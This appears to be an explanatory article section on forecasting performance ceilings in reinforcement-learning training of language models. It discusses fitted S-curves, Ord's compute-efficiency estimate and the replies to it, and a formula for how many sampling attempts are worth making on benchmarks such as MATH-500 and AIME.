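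These forecasts were easier than they sound because the curves had already begun to flatten. According to the fitted values, the longest run had made 93 percent of its total gain by 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run added only about 5 percent. The shorter forecasts also started at about 90 percent of the total gain. Forecasting from 11,000 hours, when the longest run had made only half its gain, would have been a much harder test.

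The large values of B also make the ceiling easier to locate. In the longest run, where B is 1.7, each doubling of compute late in training closes about 69 percent of the remaining gap to the ceiling. In pretraining, a doubling closes only about a fifth of the remaining gap to the floor, so the floor is much harder to locate.

### Ceilings that move

| Set-up | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
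|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard recipe | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Same, with larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Same, with longer answers allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

A forecaster who fitted a curve to the standard recipe's results would have predicted that recipe's ceiling correctly but underestimated what the same model could reach with a different recipe. Larger batches and longer answers did worse at first but later overtook the standard recipe, much as deeper image networks did in long training runs. Scout's higher ceiling suggests that the size of the smaller model was a bottleneck. Khatri and colleagues did not vary the number of problems, so more compute meant more passes through the same ones. A shortage of problems may therefore also have held the pass rate down.

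One ceiling was caused by a training failure. The program that generates the answers and the program that trains the model round numbers slightly differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token, and RL is very sensitive to that difference. In an early version of the recipe, using a more precise number format in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In the final recipe, the same change still helped Scout but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

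Some runs collapsed instead of levelling off, which the S-curve does not predict. A better warning sign is the share of answers cut off for being too long. At the standard batch size, once 10 to 15 percent of answers were cut off, the pass rate typically fell and did not recover without intervention. The stable recipe kept the share below 5 percent for most of training on the smaller model, and Scout stayed below 2 percent. Khatri and colleagues recommend tracking this share, which takes almost no extra compute.

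Entropy, which measures how varied a model's choices of next token are, was less useful for predicting performance, although other researchers had proposed it for that purpose. Runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 had nearly identical entropy at each step, but the larger batch did much better on outside tests.

### Ord's estimate and the replies

In October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL had nearly exhausted the gains it could make with little compute. He used two charts OpenAI had published of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord judged that each chart covered a hundredfold increase. Letting the model reason for a hundred times as long raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times as much RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The RL line was half as steep, so going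 from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o1 and o3 was roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggested that an equivalent improvement from test-time compute takes about 1,000 times as much. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute, the same improvement takes about a million times as much RL compute.

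Scaling up RL initially added little to total training compute because RL started from such a small share. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used only 3.75 percent as much compute for the RL of R1-Zero as for its pretraining, so a tenfold increase in RL would have raised the total by about a third. When RL and pretraining use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached this equal split. Ord expected other companies to manage perhaps one more tenfold increase before RL became too expensive to scale much further.

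One reply is that companies will look for better methods instead of making an inefficient one a million times bigger. The number-format fix supports this, since it raised a ceiling by nine percentage points without more compute. OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that RL shows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. This is consistent with Ord's view, since he agrees that more RL compute helps and disputes only how much.

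The estimate of a million would also fall to about 30,000 if RL needed one and a half times as many factors of ten as test-time compute, instead of twice as many. Ord's broader worry was that companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. That worry depended on pretraining having stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster a few months later.

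Ord's estimate is hard to reconcile with the curves of Khatri and colleagues. If accuracy can run from 0 to 100 percent, their formula fits his figures when B is about 0.3. Their own values for B ranged from 1.1 to 2.4, so going from 20 to 80 percent of the total gain took only 3 to 13 times the compute. OpenAI trained different models on different problems and has not published enough to explain the difference. If OpenAI's curves are that shallow, its RL ceilings are as hard to forecast as the floor on pretraining loss.

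### How many attempts are worth making

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling over Scaling*, looked for the point at which extra attempts at a question stop helping. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, independently of the others, the chance of at least one right answer in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. They multiply this by F, the best performance the model could reach with unlimited attempts. The next attempt then adds F × p × (1 − p)^N, which shrinks by the same fraction every time. Attempts stop being worthwhile when this gain falls below a threshold ε that the user chooses:

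N* = ln(ε / (F × p)) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

With F at 1 and a threshold of one percentage point, the formula gives these limits.

| Chance of being right per attempt | Attempts worth making |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 30% | 10 |
| 5% | 32 |
| 0.5% | 0 |

They tested the formula on MATH-500, a set of 500 school competition problems, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For each problem, they set p to the share of correct answers in 32 attempts. They then chose the threshold using 80 percent of the problems and predicted the stopping point for the rest. The predicted and observed stopping points correlated at 0.77 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger.

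This is not a forecast, because the 32 attempts used to estimate p already included the plateau. A real forecast would have to estimate p from a few attempts. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its first four attempts will all fail 81 percent of the time. The problem would then look hopeless, even though it is the kind where many attempts help.

The formula also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user without an answer key has to choose one of the answers. The next table shows the difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On GPQA's science questions, the model made independent attempts and took a majority vote. On AIME 2024, it repeatedly reconsidered its answer.

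| Attempts or rounds | GPQA, any right (%) | GPQA, vote right (%) | AIME, any right (%) | AIME, final answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 71.7 | 39.4 | 43.3 | 36.7 |
| 8 | 85.4 | 39.9 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| 32 | 96.5 | 39.4 | 70.0 | 30.0 |

On GPQA, the vote stopped improving after four attempts, while the share of questions with at least one right answer kept rising. That rise means little because each multiple-choice question has four options, and four independent random guesses would include the right answer 68 percent of the time.

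### When more thinking lowers accuracy

On AIME, going from four to eight rounds of rethinking lowered accuracy from 36.7 to 26.7 percent. The test has only 30 problems, so this is a drop from 11 right answers to 8, which could be chance. The losses after 32 rounds are harder to attribute to chance. The model had found the right answer to 21 problems at some point but abandoned it on 12, leaving 9 right at the end. The larger model found the right answer to 23 and abandoned it on only one.

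The formula assumes that a model keeps the right answer once it finds it, so it cannot represent such losses. Wang and colleagues suggest that rethinking may carry errors from one round to the next. Independent attempts usually did better. With the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, however, eight attempts scored 60.0 percent and 32 scored 53.3 percent, a difference of two problems.

### How these forecasts compare with those for depth and data

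Researchers have forecast the RL ceiling better than any other plateau so far. Error rates did not signal the 2014 limit on depth in advance, and the floor on language-model loss is still uncertain. Khatri and colleagues predicted their ceiling to within 0.01 from half a run. But they extrapolated to only two to three times the compute they had observed, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. An RL forecast is therefore mostly useful for deciding when to stop the current run.

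The forecasts do not hold when the method or base model changes. The formula of Khatri and colleagues holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data, and they leave laws that cover pretraining compute, model size and the amount of RL data to future work. Wang and colleagues likewise must re-estimate p for each model and task. OpenAI's base models have improved a lot since early 2026, so any RL ceiling OpenAI measured on older ones is probably out of date.

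A developer could test whether ceilings follow a trend with model size by running the same RL recipe on base models of four or five sizes, fitting a ceiling to each, and predicting the ceiling of the next larger model before training it. Khatri and colleagues fitted ceilings for two models, which differed in design as well as size.
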